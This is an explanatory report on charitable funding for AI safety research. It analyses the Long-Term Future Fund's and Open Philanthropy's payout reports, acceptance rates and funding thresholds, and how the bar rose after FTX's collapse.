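# Evidence on unfunded AI safety projects and rising funding bars

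## What a claim of unfunded projects can mean

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Companies, universities and governments pay for some of the work. Much of the rest depends on charitable grants, many of them small, such as a stipend for an independent researcher, a first budget for a new group, or the cost of a workshop. Funders, applicants and nonprofits in the field have often said that good projects go unfunded. Whether they are right depends on what they mean, and understanding what they mean requires some knowledge of how small grants are made.

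### Who applies and who pays

Most applicants for small grants are individuals or very young organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years the best-known source of such grants, said in its call for early 2025 that it often funded independent researchers and writers, early-stage organisations, event organisers and people changing careers. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained in a public question session that many of its grants to individuals covered a career change or a one-off project, so its managers expected to renew few of them.

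The sums are modest. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of fictional but representative requests to show donors what their money would buy. One was $7,500 to help a physics doctoral student move into AI safety over four months. Another was $2,500 for a legally trained researcher to spend two weeks writing about antitrust law and cooperation between AI companies. A third was $120,000 for a year of work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The fund's average grant in the year to March 2023 was $34,600. Large institutions often do not make grants this small, and EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, argued in 2026 that a first cheque of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

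Five funders recur in the evidence:

- Open Philanthropy is the largest. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and took a new name in November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), as it now calls itself, it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes.
- The LTFF belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with a given amount of money or time. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and 2026, when its managers decided to close it.
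- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes mainly the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn. It uses the S-process, a method in which several evaluators rank projects and funders choose how far to follow each evaluator.
- Lightspeed Grants ran a round in 2023 with the same method.
- Manifund, also dating from 2023, posts proposals in public and practises regranting: it gives individuals a budget from which they make grants on their own judgement.

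These five funding sources are partly linked. Historically, about 40% of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, so a decision by Open Philanthropy, the larger funder, could reduce the LTFF's budget.

### From form to payment

Applying takes little time. In *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, MichaelA (2021), a guest manager at one of the LTFF's sister funds, wrote that the form should take under two hours and that some successful applicants had spent ten minutes on it. EA Funds' page *Get funding for your high-impact project* later advertised grants of $1,000 to $500,000 with an application that takes less than an hour. A short application attracts people who would never have written a long proposal, including some good ones, but it also makes the number of applications a weak measure of how many serious projects there are.

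At the LTFF, someone first read each application and rejected those plainly outside the fund's purpose, such as a request from an animal shelter, without fully evaluating them. This is called a desk rejection. Each remaining application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores. If the average passed a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 before 2023, the fund approved the grant.

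The average often rested on very few opinions. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written as she stepped down as chair, Asya Bergal (2023) reported that most applications were read by only one manager besides her, and that managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. In the S-process, by contrast, evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator's ranking. Funders who want the same project share its cost. A project can therefore rank high for one funder and low for another.

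An approved grant must still pass legal checks. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers also work, reviewers who know charity law examine each approved grant, and almost all pass, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*. The applicant then signs the paperwork and waits for the money. Open Philanthropy told US nonprofits to expect payment within about a month of sending in their details, and universities, companies and foreign organisations to expect it later.

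Delays and dropouts can leave good projects unfunded even when a fund has enough money. When the LTFF began taking applications year-round, Jonas_ (2021), in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!*, set a target of 21 days for most decisions. Bergal put the median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 at 29 days and the all-time mean at 54. An applicant who needs rent money may take a safer job while waiting. Not every approval leads to a payment, either. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported that the fund recommended $6.29 million in grants and paid out $5.36 million over those eleven months.

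### Four claims behind one sentence

"Too often, great opportunities to help others go unfunded," Coefficient Giving wrote when it announced its new name. It was describing philanthropy in general, and the reasons it gave included donors' habit of choosing causes from personal experience and the lack of reliable guidance on where money does the most good. Applied to AI safety grants, a sentence like this can mean at least four things.

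The weakest claim is that funders turn down many applications. This is nearly always true, and a count of applications and decisions is enough to establish it. From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF accepted 37.4% of the applications it received, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Most applications failed, although the fund's managers had said at the start of that period that they had money to spare. More money would not have led the LTFF to fund all of them, since its stated policy was to refuse any project it expected to do net harm, however much it raised.

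A stronger claim is that projects above a funder's own bar go unfunded, where the bar is the lowest judged quality at which the funder will still make a grant. To back this claim, a funder has to show its scores, the cost of everything above the bar and the money it had. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) did not try to save money from one year to the next. It raised its threshold when donations fell and meant to lower it when they rose. A fund that always fits its bar to its cash will never have an unfunded project above the bar, because it responds to a shortage by raising the bar. The claim is therefore informative only when the funder names a bar that does not depend on this year's cash, such as last year's threshold. Donors can also judge projects near the bar themselves, because the LTFF has published disguised versions of grants it narrowly accepted or rejected and invited readers to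 donate if such projects seemed worth the money.

A fund can't tell from its own files whether those projects would get money elsewhere, because that depends on other funders' decisions. Someone has to find out what the applicants did next. MichaelA advised people to apply to several funders at once, and knew of at least one grantee whom two funders approved and whose cost they then split. The LTFF forwarded some applications to other funders. By the time it closed in 2026, it had shared almost all its applications, where the applicants agreed, with Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the S-process, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. If several funders reject the same project, adding up their rejected requests counts it more than once. But funders in this field share advisers, donors and ideas about what is good, so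 an applicant whom one has refused may do badly with the next, even without the suspicion that a refusal itself arouses (the problem of adverse selection).

The broadest claim is that funders neglect a whole type of work. Rejected applications are poor evidence for this, because people seldom apply for money they believe nobody gives. Better evidence would be a survey of what each funder supports, how large its grants are, and what legal limits it faces. The claim seems to have been true of Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety. The ARM Fund says its team was the first to fund them, through the LTFF, while other funders doubted the value of public communication outside papers and dense blog posts. This is a funder's account of its own success, but it identifies a type of project and a reason for the neglect. Legal risk can also leave a type of work underfunded, even at a fund that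 has money. The LTFF's departing head wrote in 2026 that grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy had taken disproportionate time and created legal risk, and that he had come to limit what he would consider.

### Ten applications

An invented example shows how far these claims can differ in size. Suppose that a fund receives ten applications, scores them on the LTFF's scale, lists them from best to worst and adds up the requests as it goes down the list. (The LTFF did the same with six months of real applications in 2023.)

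| Application | Score | Request | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B | 3.8 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| C | 3.4 | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| D | 3.1 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| E | 2.9 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| F | 2.6 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| G | 2.3 | $30,000 | $380,000 |
| H | 2.1 | $70,000 | $450,000 |
| I | 1.2 | $120,000 | $570,000 |
| J | −1.5 | $80,000 | $650,000 |

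The fund has $200,000, which covers projects A to D. Its stated bar is 2.5. Of the six unfunded projects, E and F are above the bar and G, H, I and J are below it. The six asked for $450,000 in total, and a fundraiser could truthfully call that the unfunded amount, but the fund would reject G, H, I and J at this bar whatever its budget. Its funding gap is the money needed for every project above the stated bar minus the money expected, which is $350,000 − $200,000 = $150,000. That amount would fund E and F. E is the marginal grant, the one that a slightly larger budget would add.

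Now let the bar and the budget move while the ten projects stay as they are.

| Stated bar | Cost of all above it | Gap with $200,000 | Gap with $300,000 | Gap with $450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | $200,000 | none | none; $100,000 left over | none; $250,000 left over |
| 2.5 | $350,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | none; $100,000 left over |
| 2.0 | $450,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | none |

If the fund has $200,000, it can report a shortage of $250,000 or no shortage, depending on whether it sets the bar at 2.0 or 3.0. A published gap is therefore almost meaningless unless the bar is published too, and gaps from two different years are comparable only if the bar was the same in both.

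Small scoring errors can also change the gap. If the manager who read F had given it 2.4 instead of 2.6, the gap at a bar of 2.5 would drop from $150,000 to $50,000. The LTFF said its scores were precise only near the threshold, since managers mostly wanted to know whether an application would pass. A gap calculated for a much lower bar therefore depends on less precise scores.

A fund's budget also may not divide evenly among projects. With $300,000, the fund pays for A to E and has $50,000 left, half of what F needs. It may offer F a smaller grant, as EA Funds often did, so that some version of the project goes ahead but part of the request is unfunded. If another funder pays for E, the original gap shrinks by $50,000, but the first fund has still refused six applicants. If another funder would have paid for A anyway, the $40,000 spent on A achieved less than it seems, because A had counterfactual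 funding, meaning money it would have received had this fund not paid.

### When good projects were the scarce input

The right-hand column of the second table, at a bar of 2.5, roughly matches how grantmakers described their position before 2023. They could pay for everything they liked and still had money left. MichaelA wrote in October 2021 that a lack of good applications limited the impact of EA Funds more than a lack of funding did. In 2022 an LTFF manager, replying to a forum reader who was surprised at how many applicants succeeded, said the fund was held back far more by a lack of great applications than by a lack of cash. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a July 2023 essay, a researcher on an LTFF grant recalled hearing much the same from grantmakers for several years. This implied at the time that spare money should go to finding and training people who could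 run projects.

There is some reason to discount these statements. They came with an appeal to apply, and a manager who wants more applications has no reason to emphasize a limited budget. If the standard for "great" is high enough, such applications will also be scarce at any level of funding. Still, the managers saw both the scores and the accounts. The LTFF later disclosed that before November 2022, when its threshold was 2.0, it had never spent as much as $7.5 million in any six months. It attributed this to too few applications above that threshold, which is consistent with the managers' statements.

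The belief was most accurate for small grants. In the 2020 question session, one LTFF manager said that supporting three organisations at $500,000 a year each would use up almost the whole budget, and he named such support among the most promising uses for extra money. He added that the fund lacked the capacity to judge organisations of that size. Even when funding was plentiful, then, the LTFF's budget limited the kind of grant it could consider, though it usually had enough money for the applications it received.

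By July 2023 the position had reversed, according to the same essay, which relied mostly on word of mouth. A version of the older view returned in 2026, when EA Funds launched the LTFF's successor. EA Funds expected a lot of new money from people made rich by AI, and argued that organisations able to use it were scarce. In the same announcement it asked for donations, because the new fund had about $1 million and EA Funds saw opportunities to use several times that.

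## Reading a fund's payout reports

The LTFF's payout reports provide a way to check what its managers said about when funding was plentiful and when it was short. Each report lists the grants made in a period and opens with a few totals. Three of them cover the shift from plenty to shortage. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported on July to December 2021, when grantmakers still described good projects as the scarce resource. Bergal and colleagues covered January 2022 to April 2023, when money became harder to find. Zhang and colleagues covered May 2023 to March 2024, which included the months when the fund was strictest. The monthly payments and average grants below were calculated by dividing the published totals.

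| Period | Paid | Grants paid | Paid per month | Average grant | Accepted, leaving out desk rejections | Accepted, counting desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2021 | $2.08M | 34 | $0.35M | $61,000 | 54% | not given |
| January 2022–April 2023 | $12.16M | 327 | $0.76M | $37,000 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023–March 2024 | $5.36M | 141 | $0.49M | $38,000 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

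These rows add up to 502 grants and $19.6 million, so more than half of what the fund gave away in nine years went out in these 33 months.

The table uses money paid, which is usually less than the managers approved. For the sixteen months to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues reported $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid, but the heading of the same web page says $12.6 million, possibly a misprint of the paid figure. In the eleven months to March 2024, the fund accepted 159 applications and paid 141 grants. The gap between the money approved and the money paid is about $52,000 for each of the 18 unpaid grants, which is above the average grant but plausible.

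Some approved projects drop out for reasons unrelated to the fund's budget. In late 2021, applicants withdrew three projects worth $102,000 after the fund approved them. The managers also passed two grants worth $110,000 to private donors because they doubted that a charity could properly pay for open-ended research or independent study.

### The fall after April 2023

The acceptance rate falls in every row of the table. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, which could explain why a smaller share succeeded. But the fund also grew, from about 6 grants a month in late 2021 to about 20 a month over the following sixteen months, and its monthly spending more than doubled.

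Crowding explains much less after April 2023. Zhang and colleagues counted 825 applications in eleven months, or 75 a month, down from 90 a month in early 2023. The acceptance rate nevertheless dropped by about half, and payments fell from about $0.76 million to $0.49 million a month. More applicants can lower the acceptance rate, but that doesn't by itself reduce the number of grants, which fell from about 20 a month to 13. The average grant hardly changed, so the LTFF was economising by funding fewer projects.

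The remaining explanations are a stricter fund, weaker applications or slower work. Zhang and colleagues support the first. They wrote that the fund's bar rose several times because it was short of ready cash, peaked around September 2023, and had returned to roughly its early-2023 level by the time of their report. As for weaker applications, the Long-Term Future Fund described the quality and number of applications in 2023 as unusually high. It was asking for donations at the time, so it had a reason to praise the applications, but there is no sign in either document that the managers thought the applicants were getting worse.

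### Which applications does the rate count?

Zhang and colleagues published the fractions behind their rates, 159/672 and 159/825. Bergal and colleagues gave only percentages for the sixteen months to April 2023, and the figures do not agree when one tries to recover the counts from them.

The fund's monthly averages and its acceptance rate imply different numbers of applications. Twelve months at 69 applications and four at 90 make 828 + 360 = 1,188. But if 327 grants were 37.4% of all applications, there were about 874 applications, of which 654 got past the first reading (327 is 50.0% of 654). The two totals differ by 314, more than a quarter of the larger one. Accepting 37.4% of 1,188 applications would mean 444 acceptances, 117 more than the number of grants the fund paid.

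The LTFF gave a separate count in its 2023 fundraising post, which said that it had received 878 applications and funded 263 of them between March 2022 and March 2023, an acceptance rate of 30.0%. If that period runs from the start of March 2022 to the end of February 2023, the monthly averages imply 870 applications, which is very close. The averages therefore look sound, and the error seems to be in the 37.4% figure.

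Several explanations are possible:

- **Approved grants that had not gone out.** The fund had recommended $0.84 million more than it had paid. At the average grant size this is about 23 grants. To make up all 117, the unpaid grants would have had to average about $7,000, and at least one approved grant still awaiting payment, to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, was for $220,000.
- **Delay.** Some applications from early 2023 were still waiting for a decision in April, while some decisions of early 2022 concerned applications from 2021. Shifting the window back by two months gives about 1,078 applications and a rate of 30%. That removes about a third of the discrepancy.
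- **Withdrawn and held applications.** In mid-2023 the fund put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its bar on hold while it waited for donations. If the managers left these cases and withdrawn applications out of the count, the published rate would be higher than the share of applicants who got money. About 200 such cases would close the rest of the gap, but Bergal and colleagues gave no number for either kind.
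- **A mismatch of periods.** Dividing sixteen months of grants by the 878 applications of the shorter period gives 37.2%, suspiciously near the published figure. But it isn't the published figure, and the resemblance may be an accident.

Bergal and colleagues did not define the 37.4% rate where they stated it, and the fund's published totals are not enough to confirm any of these explanations. It is safest to treat 37.4% as a share of some narrower group, perhaps applications with a final decision, and to use 28% to 30% for the share of all applicants who received money.

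This changes the longer history quite a lot. The next table divides grants by applications in the same way for each period, and adds 2020, when the LTFF still took applications in three rounds a year. The counts for 2020 and late 2021 are nearly identical by coincidence, since the first covers twelve months and the second covers six.

| Period | Applications | Applications per month | Grants | Grants as a share of applications |
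|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 18 | 34 | 16% |
| July–December 2021 | about 210 | 35 | 34 | 16% |
| January 2022–April 2023 | about 1,190 | 74 | 327 | 28% |
| May 2023–March 2024 | 825 | 75 | 141 | 17% |

The published success rates decline from 54% in late 2021, but the share of all applicants who succeeded rises in 2022 and then returns to about its earlier level. The 54% is based on only about 63 fully evaluated applications, out of some 210 received. Most of the others must have been rejected at first reading or still been waiting for a decision at the end of the year.

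These numbers are rough. The fund was growing fast in late 2021, so many of that period's applications probably led to grants in 2022, which makes the fund look too harsh in the first period and too generous in the second. Zhang and colleagues may also have counted only decided applications in the 825. If so, the fund received more than 825, the true share was below 17%, and we can no longer conclude from the comparison with 90 a month that applications fell. These uncertainties don't affect the drop in grants and spending.

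The LTFF funded about one application in six in 2020, when grantmakers generally complained of too few good projects, and about the same share in 2023–24, when it was appealing for money. A low acceptance rate, such as 19.3%, is therefore not proof of a shortage of money. The fall in grants and payments, with no comparable fall in applications, is much better evidence.

### Slow decisions

The growth in applications also slowed the fund down. In the year to March 2023 it made nearly eight times as many grants as in 2020, but its managers were still part-time and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. The departing chair thought this arrangement was basically unsuited to the workload. Even conscientious people find it hard to keep reliable hours on a second job, and none of the managers had a boss at the fund to hold them to a deadline. She had also become a bottleneck, because she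 assigned the applications, tracked their deadlines and gave a second opinion on most of them.

Two changes made this worse. The first was the move to year-round applications, which the chair had pushed for and still defended. It brought in projects that other funders missed, but managers who had been able to plan around a busy stretch in each round now had a separate deadline for every applicant. The second was the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to the field. More people applied to the LTFF, each decision mattered more because there was less money elsewhere, and at least one manager was busy with the aftermath. The chair considered the fund significantly less reliable over the next eight months. She rewrote the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadlines and that they should apply elsewhere too.

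More staff would have helped, but they were hard to recruit, especially in technical alignment research, because the people best able to judge such work usually preferred to do it themselves. The chair partly agreed with that preference, which she admitted made her a poor recruiter.

The median response time of 29 days doesn't reflect much of the delay, because a median is insensitive to the slowest cases. The all-time mean was nearly twice as long, and the chair acknowledged that a small number of applicants had waited a very long time. If someone gives up after three months and takes another job, the fund may record a withdrawal or an application that nobody finished reading. If the acceptance rate excludes such cases, it doesn't reflect the loss of those projects.

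### What the reports leave out

Payout reports are records of grants, so they contain almost nothing about the projects that got no money. They do not give the total that rejected applicants asked for, which makes unmet need hard to estimate in dollars. The LTFF declined 666 applications in the eleven months to March 2024. Multiplying that number by the average recommended grant, about $40,000, gives a nearly worthless estimate of $26 million, because there is no reason to think that rejected requests had the same average as accepted ones. Grant sizes also varied widely. One reader of the fund's 2023 post calculated that they ran from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. In addition, 153 of the 666 rejections were desk rejections.

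A reader also can't judge how good the rejected projects were, because the write-ups describe successful applications. Zhang and colleagues warned that even the grants they highlighted were probably not typical of the fund's average grant, and certainly not of its marginal ones. A few write-ups do show how close a decision was. The fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other shared infrastructure for people in AI safety. The manager in charge strongly favoured the grant, but two others who had looked at it closely were not convinced it met the bar, partly because the group was running about fifteen projects at once. The decision went to a vote.

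The fund approved the grant, as it tends to when one manager is very enthusiastic and the rest are neutral. The reasoning is that this approach finds more exceptional projects than relying on general agreement. Presumably, some projects that several managers quite liked went unfunded because no manager was very enthusiastic, but a list of grants doesn't show how many.

Private grants leave a smaller gap in the reports. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees (16% of the total) asked the LTFF not to report on them publicly. They received $1.41 million, or 12% of the money. In the following eleven months, 13 grantees who received $529,819 were left out of the public record, and another 25 who received $790,251 were listed anonymously. About a quarter of the money in that period therefore went to people outsiders could not identify or follow up on. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main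 author, had come to dislike the practice. He suspected that some grantees wanted anonymity only because having a public funding source can be a nuisance, and noted that another manager disagreed.

A more serious difficulty for studying AI safety is that the totals cover everything the LTFF funded. In late 2021 this included $250,000 towards a biology degree for a student who hoped to work on biological risks, $50,000 for a campaign to change American voting methods and $27,000 for a study of islands that might survive a catastrophe that blocks out the sun. These three grants made up 16% of the half-year's payments. In 2022 the fund paid $200,000 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, which may or may not count as AI safety. When the LTFF closed, it said that in practice it had come to focus mostly on AI risk over the last few years. That suggests the later totals are a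 better guide to the field than the earlier ones, but Zhang and colleagues, like their predecessors, didn't break down applications or acceptance rates by subject. Readers can work out the AI share of the public grants by sorting them by hand, but they can't do the same for the rejections.

The reports also became less detailed as the fund grew. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained that their write-ups were shorter than before because they had more grants and limited time. The fund then stopped requiring full write-ups and relied on a public database of grants. Its chair defended the change by arguing that explaining old grants took time managers could spend on new ones. As a result, outsiders had less information just as money was getting scarce.

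### After March 2024

The LTFF never published another narrative report. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders updated every few weeks, the public database shows 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025. That compares with 141 grants in the eleven months to March 2024.

A mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that the fund paid out $3 million in 2025, and noted in a footnote that past payouts had been higher but that the fund had posted no report in a long time. The compiler later replaced this estimate with the database total, which was 60% lower. That total may still rise, as the 2026 figure did when EA Funds added seven back-dated grants, taking it from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks. A separate payout chart on the EA Funds site shows $1.52 million for 2026. The database also omits private grants, but these would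 add only about $150,000 to the 2025 total if they made up 10% to 12% of the money, as they did before.

Part of the drop has an administrative cause. The Animal Welfare Fund, which is also part of EA Funds, reported that all of EA Funds had paused grantmaking from 1 June to 31 July 2025. A two-month pause cannot explain a fall of this size, but payments may also have lagged behind approvals. In the second half of 2025, the Animal Welfare Fund approved 21 grants worth $2.48 million and had paid 11 of them, worth $0.94 million, by the time of its report. If the LTFF had a similar backlog, its 2025 payments would understate what its managers approved.

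A lack of cash is an unlikely explanation, because the LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, roughly three times what the database records for 2025. The fund stopped publishing application counts along with its reports, so nobody outside it can tell how many people applied in 2024 and 2025, how many the managers turned down, and how many were left waiting.

EA Funds has promised quarterly reports from the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, starting before the end of 2026. They should include response times and a breakdown of grants by subject and size. EA Funds did not mention the number of rejected applications or the amounts requested in them in its announcement.

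## How a funding bar is set and how far it rose

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports show that it became stricter in 2023, but they don't quantify its bar. In August 2023, during a fundraising drive, the fund separately disclosed the average score an application had needed before and after FTX collapsed, and described the kinds of project that met each threshold. Open Philanthropy also raised its bar in this period but released much less detail.

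### What the scores mean

On the LTFF's scale from −5 to +5, zero is supposed to mean a grant would do as much good as burning the money. A negative score means the project would do net harm even if it cost nothing. Not all managers used the scale this way. One wrote that a project that seemed slightly harmful on weak evidence would still get a low positive score, so that more confident colleagues could outvote the manager. Another gave such projects a negative score and offered to change or delete it if colleagues felt strongly. The fund had once tried weighting the votes but gave that up.

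With only two or three scorers, habits like these can decide whether a project is funded. Suppose one manager gives a project +4 and a colleague has doubts. If the colleague enters +0.5, the average is 2.25, which was enough in early 2022. If the colleague enters −1 instead, the average is 1.5 and the project is not funded.

The scores also don't measure value for money directly, since managers mainly used them to judge whether an application would pass. One manager guessed that his colleagues did explicit calculations for between 5% and 20% of grants. Another usually compared each application with an imagined "breakeven" grant that only just deserved funding. If the breakeven grant costs $30,000 and an applicant asks for $90,000, the project has to be worth more than three breakeven grants. The managers judged parts of a request the same way. Zhang and colleagues reported that when the fund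 gave Robert Miles $121,575, the managers thought his other projects were less valuable than his videos, but the manager in charge considered even those projects much better than a marginal grant.

### From 2.0 to 2.9 and back

Until November 2022, an application needed an average score of 2.0. The fund then raised the threshold to 2.5 because FTX's collapse had reduced the money available to the whole field, and kept it there until July 2023. By August it was 2.9, because the fund was approving grants faster than donations came in.

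The threshold may have gone even higher at the September 2023 peak, for which Zhang and colleagues gave no score. They credited the later fall to donors, who had used up a matching offer from Open Philanthropy. The threshold was probably about 2.5 by spring 2024, because the bar was back at roughly its early-2023 level. The series stops when the fund ended, because EA Funds set up the successor as a separate fund with a new team.

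When the fund's chair applied the new threshold of 2.5 to grants the fund had made earlier in 2022 under the old threshold of 2.0, she found that 28% would have failed. In mid-2023, the managers put on hold roughly the lowest 40% of the grants that had passed 2.5. If both figures applied to the same pool, 72 of every 100 grants that passed the old bar would pass the new one, and about 43 would also avoid the hold. This estimate is rough because the first figure describes grants from 2022 and the second describes applications from 2023.

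The hold was meant to be temporary, and the chair expected to make several of the grants once the fundraising was over. But it could have the same effect as a rejection for an applicant who needed an answer. At least one person applied at the end of April, wrote twice without getting a reply, and learned of the policy only from the fund's published report. A manager apologised and said that an email explaining the situation had just gone out.

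### What each threshold would buy

The August 2023 post also showed donors what kinds of projects lay near the funding bar. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top, as in the invented example of ten applications. He then divided them into tiers by how much the fund would have to raise to reach them. He and Linchuan Zhang picked applications at random from each tier, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional ones. The table gives one example from each tier.

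| Raised for six months | Corresponding threshold | A grant that this tier would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | not given | $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $50,000 for a technology consultant to advise a US think tank on a new division for existential risk |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests for models |
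| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into the theory of agents, after an earlier training grant with few results |
| $10 million | lower than the fund had ever used | $2,000 for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think was especially useful |

The threshold of 2.9 fell somewhere inside the $5 million tier. In August 2023 the fund would therefore have funded the think-tank adviser and refused the computer scientist with the disappointing earlier grant. It might or might not have funded the master's graduate and a $15,000 Spanish translation of a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity. A donor deciding whether to give was in effect deciding whether projects like these last two were worth the money.

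Some of the projects between 2.0 and 2.5 would seem optional to many donors, such as a $10,000 workshop on project management for staff of organisations in the field. Others covered ordinary research costs, such as $11,000 for human ratings in studies comparing ways to fine-tune language models.

Zhang described the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who asks for a stipend of perhaps six to twelve months to work on a project that excites a well-known mentor but not the fund's managers. The applicant has shown interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang put the median application of this kind just above 2.0 and a little below 2.5. The first rise in the bar therefore turned it from a likely success into a likely rejection, months before the fund ran short of cash.

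The tiers roughly agree with the chair's figure of 28%, although that figure counts grants rather than dollars and comes from a different batch of applications. Funding everything above 2.0 would have cost $7.5 million over six months, and funding everything above 2.5 would have cost $5 million, so the half-point rise cut the cost by a third. The 40% hold is also consistent with the tiers. If the held grants were of average size, the hold would have cut a $5 million budget to about $3 million, which is within the range where the fund placed its 2.9 threshold.

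The top and bottom tiers are less realistic. With only $100,000 to give away, many managers would have quit, and the rest would have spent more effort referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, the fund might have looked for better projects instead of funding lower-ranked applications. A reader also pointed out that choosing examples at random, regardless of size, gives too much prominence to small grants, because most of a donor's money goes to large ones. The fund accepted the criticism.

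### Just below the line

By November 2023 the fund knew better how much it could spend each month, and could describe its marginal grants more narrowly. The Long-Term Future Fund published ten fictional grants that it had only just rejected, each based on between one and three real applications from the previous three months. They cost from $7,000 to $130,000 and add up to $467,000, and nine of the ten concerned AI. They include:

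- $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to spend six months preparing for a job in AI safety, on half his previous salary;
- $30,000 for a report urging investors in technology companies to press for safety practices, by someone who had worked in responsible investment for three years;
- $10,000 for an immigration lawyer, so that a British think-tank fellow with informal job offers from the US government could obtain a green card;
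- $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research in an expensive city.

These were among the best applications the fund had turned down, so they are weak evidence about the average rejection. They do support the claim that money was the obstacle, as long as the projects just above the bar were not much better. When a reader asked about this, the fund said that the grants it had narrowly accepted looked much the same, and that it saw no sharp drop in quality around the bar, although there had been one at other times. When quality does drop sharply below the bar, the extra projects that a somewhat larger budget would fund are much worse, so the fund loses little by rejecting them.

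The fund fairly regularly tried to fund such projects by offering less money. A project that achieves the same results for 20% less does 25% more good per dollar, which could lift it over the bar. But a 20% cut often made a grant unattractive to people who had other options.

By spring 2024, the bar had fallen enough that Zhang and colleagues told donors to read the November list as grants the fund would now narrowly accept. The projects described were the same, but the fund had more money. This is unusually direct evidence that good projects went unfunded in late 2023 for lack of money, though it doesn't show whether the real applicants behind the list ever got their grants.

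A third set of examples came in late 2024, when the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* described nine projects, costing $566,000 in all, that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. One was $25,000 for an international lawyer to finish a book on catastrophic risk from AI, and another was $65,000 for three people to spend three months building a test of goal-directed behaviour in language models. Most of the applicants had published research, whereas several on the 2023 list were changing careers. The bar may have risen again, or the applications may have improved, but the comparison is weak because the later descriptions give far more space to credentials and there is no score or verdict for each project.

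### Open Philanthropy's pause

When FTX failed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its longtermist programmes, which aimed to protect humanity's long-run future and included AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It kept its existing promises and still considered urgent requests that were very likely to pass a higher bar. It expected to raise the bar because projects that had relied on FTX's foundation would now come to it for money, a fall in Meta's share price had reduced its own capital, and the field was growing. It did not yet know how far the bar would rise, and it had never defined the bar precisely. Instead, it relied on general guidance about which requests its staff should fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

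Some readers objected that this was the wrong time to be stricter. They argued that the projects and people were still there and FTX's grantmakers had already vetted them, so an extra dollar should do an unusually large amount of good. They also argued that a funder that expects its bar to fall later should lower it now. Others replied that FTX's support did not prove a project was worth continuing, and that a grant of about three months to help people wind down might be a better use of money than a year's extension. One reader who defended the FTX projects still agreed that the bar should rise somewhat after a large, unexpected loss of funding.

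The new guidance was ready within about two months. According to Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (January 2023), team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and the organisation divided the ranking into tiers. It then compared what it would have spent by funding everything down to a given tier with what it could afford each year.

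To find that amount, Open Philanthropy calculated how fast it could spend and still have its money last 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends about 8% of its starting capital each year will last about 20 years, and one that spends about 5.5% will last about 50. Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in the top four tiers. It would fund the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

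About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grant dollars over the 18 months would have reached the fourth tier or better, and about 70% would have reached the fifth or better. Its best single estimate was that 55% would have passed the new bar. The difference between the remaining 45% and the LTFF's 28% doesn't show that Open Philanthropy tightened more, because Open Philanthropy's figure measures dollars over a longer period and depends on how many fifth-tier grants it would choose to make.

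A higher bar also affected the two funders' spending differently. Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist giving to stay level or grow in the following years, because so many more good projects lacked another funder. It had deliberately kept its spending low enough that, even if it doubled, its capital would last about 20 years. So when it refused a fifth-tier project in 2023, it had the money but was keeping it for later grants that it expected to be better. The LTFF did not save from year to year, so when it refused a similar project, it did not have the money.

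### The bar after 2023

Open Philanthropy's refusals became harder to interpret in 2024, when Good Ventures, its main funder, withdrew from a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Because this was a change of scope, projects in those areas would have lost their funding regardless of quality. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees.

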